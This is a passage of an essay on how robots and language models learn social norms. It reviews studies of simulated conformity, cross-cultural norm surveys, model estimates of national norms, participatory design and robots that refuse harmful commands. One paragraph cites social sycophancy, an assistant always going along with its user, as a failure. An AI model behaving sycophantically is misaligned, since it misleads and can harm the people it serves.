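Simulating the staff with language models would be a poor substitute. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had groups of 20 simulated people discuss a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. YS told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy and wanted to fit in. Across eight models, 64 to 94 per cent of these opponents voiced no opposition in public. YS then inserted a message from someone who openly objected and asked whether anyone else felt the same. For seven of the models, opposition rose by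 more than 30 percentage points in at most 26 of the 100 scenarios.

These figures are rough, because YS scored statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming. The instructions also encouraged conformity, though 52 to 92 per cent conformed even without that encouragement. YS cites studies in which real people changed their behaviour quickly once researchers revealed what everyone privately thought. A company that trusted the simulation might therefore overestimate how attached its staff were to a norm.

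### How much norms differ and how fast they change

The survey of 90 societies in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* suggests that much of what a robot learns in one country could apply in another. Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People in different societies also largely agreed on what was wrong with an act. They tended to see kissing in a job interview as vulgar, laughing loudly in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies as lacking sense.

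Societies differed in how much these faults mattered to them. Those that gave care and liberty priority over loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. A designer therefore can't adapt a robot to a new country just by making it stricter or more relaxed about everything. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) used a similar theory to predict 76 per cent of the variation in moral norms about 19 contested behaviours in 42 societies. Such a theory may help a designer anticipate what people in a country will accept, but it can't justify their norms.

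Most norms also changed slowly. The table compares ratings from 2000–2003 with ratings from 2023–2024 in 22 societies, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

| Behaviour | Average change | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 46% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 96% |
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |

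Even the largest change was only about a ninth of the scale, so a robot with twenty-year-old ratings would still get most everyday behaviour right. It would rate crying as less appropriate than people now do, and arguing as more appropriate. Two surveys twenty years apart can't detect a norm that changed and then changed back. These came before and after the worst of the pandemic, so they would have missed a few years in which people kept their distance. The samples were also not representative, since many participants were students.

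### What language models know about other countries

Language models predict average American ratings so well that designers might hope to get local norms from them. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating of all 150 combinations of behaviour and situation in each of the 90 societies.

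The second column of the table shows how large the differences between societies were in the models' estimates, compared with the survey. The third shows how well the models identified which societies were stricter or more permissive about each scenario, where 1 is a perfect score. The last two show how many respondents were further from their own society's average than the model was.

| Model | Size of differences | Correlation | People it beat, average society | People it beat, worst society |
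|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 55% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 46% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 82% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 58% | 4% |

The models were good at predicting which acts were generally acceptable. Within a society, their estimates correlated with people's ratings at between 0.83 and 0.87 on average. But they underestimated the differences between societies and were often wrong about which ones were stricter. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary acts such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour.

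In the American study by Strimling and colleagues, GPT-5 beat 97.8 per cent of people even with its estimates rounded to whole numbers, but here it beat only 94 per cent in its best society, so part of the drop probably comes from differences between the two tests. Errors were larger in less developed societies, mostly because their norms were less typical and their ratings less spread out. Asking in the local language improved the estimates modestly, but it didn't help any of the models reproduce the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

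When the researchers named no country, the models' answers resembled those they gave for the United States. A company in Lagos that asked a language model how a receptionist should behave, without mentioning Nigeria, would probably get the model's idea of American manners.

The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been correct for 56 per cent of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct for 65 per cent, but the other three models were correct for only 46 to 52 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a designer would need local ratings to find out.

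### Asking people and letting them adjust the norms

Coggins and Steinert want researchers to keep working on norm-compliant robots. They recommend drawing on social science, updating robots' norms regularly, and involving users, including people from marginalised groups, in design. Designers could use focus groups to ask whether people endorse a norm or follow it only because others expect them to.

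These steps would probably have prevented the receptionist robot's mistake. But people who hide an opinion from their colleagues may also hide it in a focus group with those colleagues, so designers would need to ask in private too. Designers would also still have to decide what to do when a minority's wishes conflict with the majority's. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation* (2022) also recommends participatory design, but adds that robots would have to determine when to seek common ground and when to preserve differences.

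Another remedy is to let each user or community adjust the norms. This works well for a robot that deals only with the people who adjusted it. But a receptionist robot mainly deals with visitors, who had no say in how the staff set it up. A community may also choose norms that harm some of its members, and someone then has to decide whether to overrule the community.

Predicting individual judgements, as StARS does, would at least keep the majority's ratings from overriding one person's. But a first-time visitor hasn't rated anything, so the robot would have to judge her by her appearance or by people it classes as similar, which brings back the risk of stereotyping. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), language models distinguished norms from personal choices. They allowed 32.6 per cent of options as a personal choice, and 17.2 percentage points fewer as a matter of social norms. When they answered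 repeatedly in the role of a described person, they were less consistent about personal choices. The models may therefore be able to predict that people will depart from norms, but not which person will.

Fiedler would rather start from values such as fairness, privacy and respect for people's choices than from existing norms. This allows a robot to depart from an unjust custom, but values conflict too. Fiedler wants robots to support each person's unique needs without collecting personal data to adapt to them. A robot can't do much to support those needs without collecting some personal data, and whoever decides which matters more is again choosing for other people.

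### Robots that object

A machine could also refuse a bad request. Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that robots must be able to reject commands that violate norms and could harm people. An assistant that always went along with its user would show something like social sycophancy, and a robot that did the same might do more harm because it can act physically.

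The reasons a robot gives for refusing a command can affect what people infer about it. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, describes someone who tells a robot to fetch a colleague's backpack in order to break into his laptop. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, it implies that a stronger robot would have helped, but if it mentions only that stealing is wrong, people may think it could have carried the bag. In an experiment, the researchers varied how wrong and how difficult a command was, from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at her. Participants' preferred replies suggested that a robot should consistently give the moral reason, and add the practical one in some situations.

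People's preferences aren't a safe guide to how machines should behave either. Hanson and colleagues warn that a robot that matches people's expectations of a polite refusal may reinforce sexist stereotypes, for instance if they expect a feminine-sounding robot to refuse more gently. Customs for expressing disapproval also vary between societies. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues found that where people consider physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they consider gossip more appropriate. A household robot that adapted to this custom might gossip about the people it lives with, which few of them would want.

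Robots that call out bad behaviour could also be used for surveillance, a danger that *Hidden Complexities* raises in connection with the police. A robot's ability to object also leaves open whose norms it should apply. The receptionist robot asked a visitor to uncover her face because its programmers considered covering it a breach of a norm.
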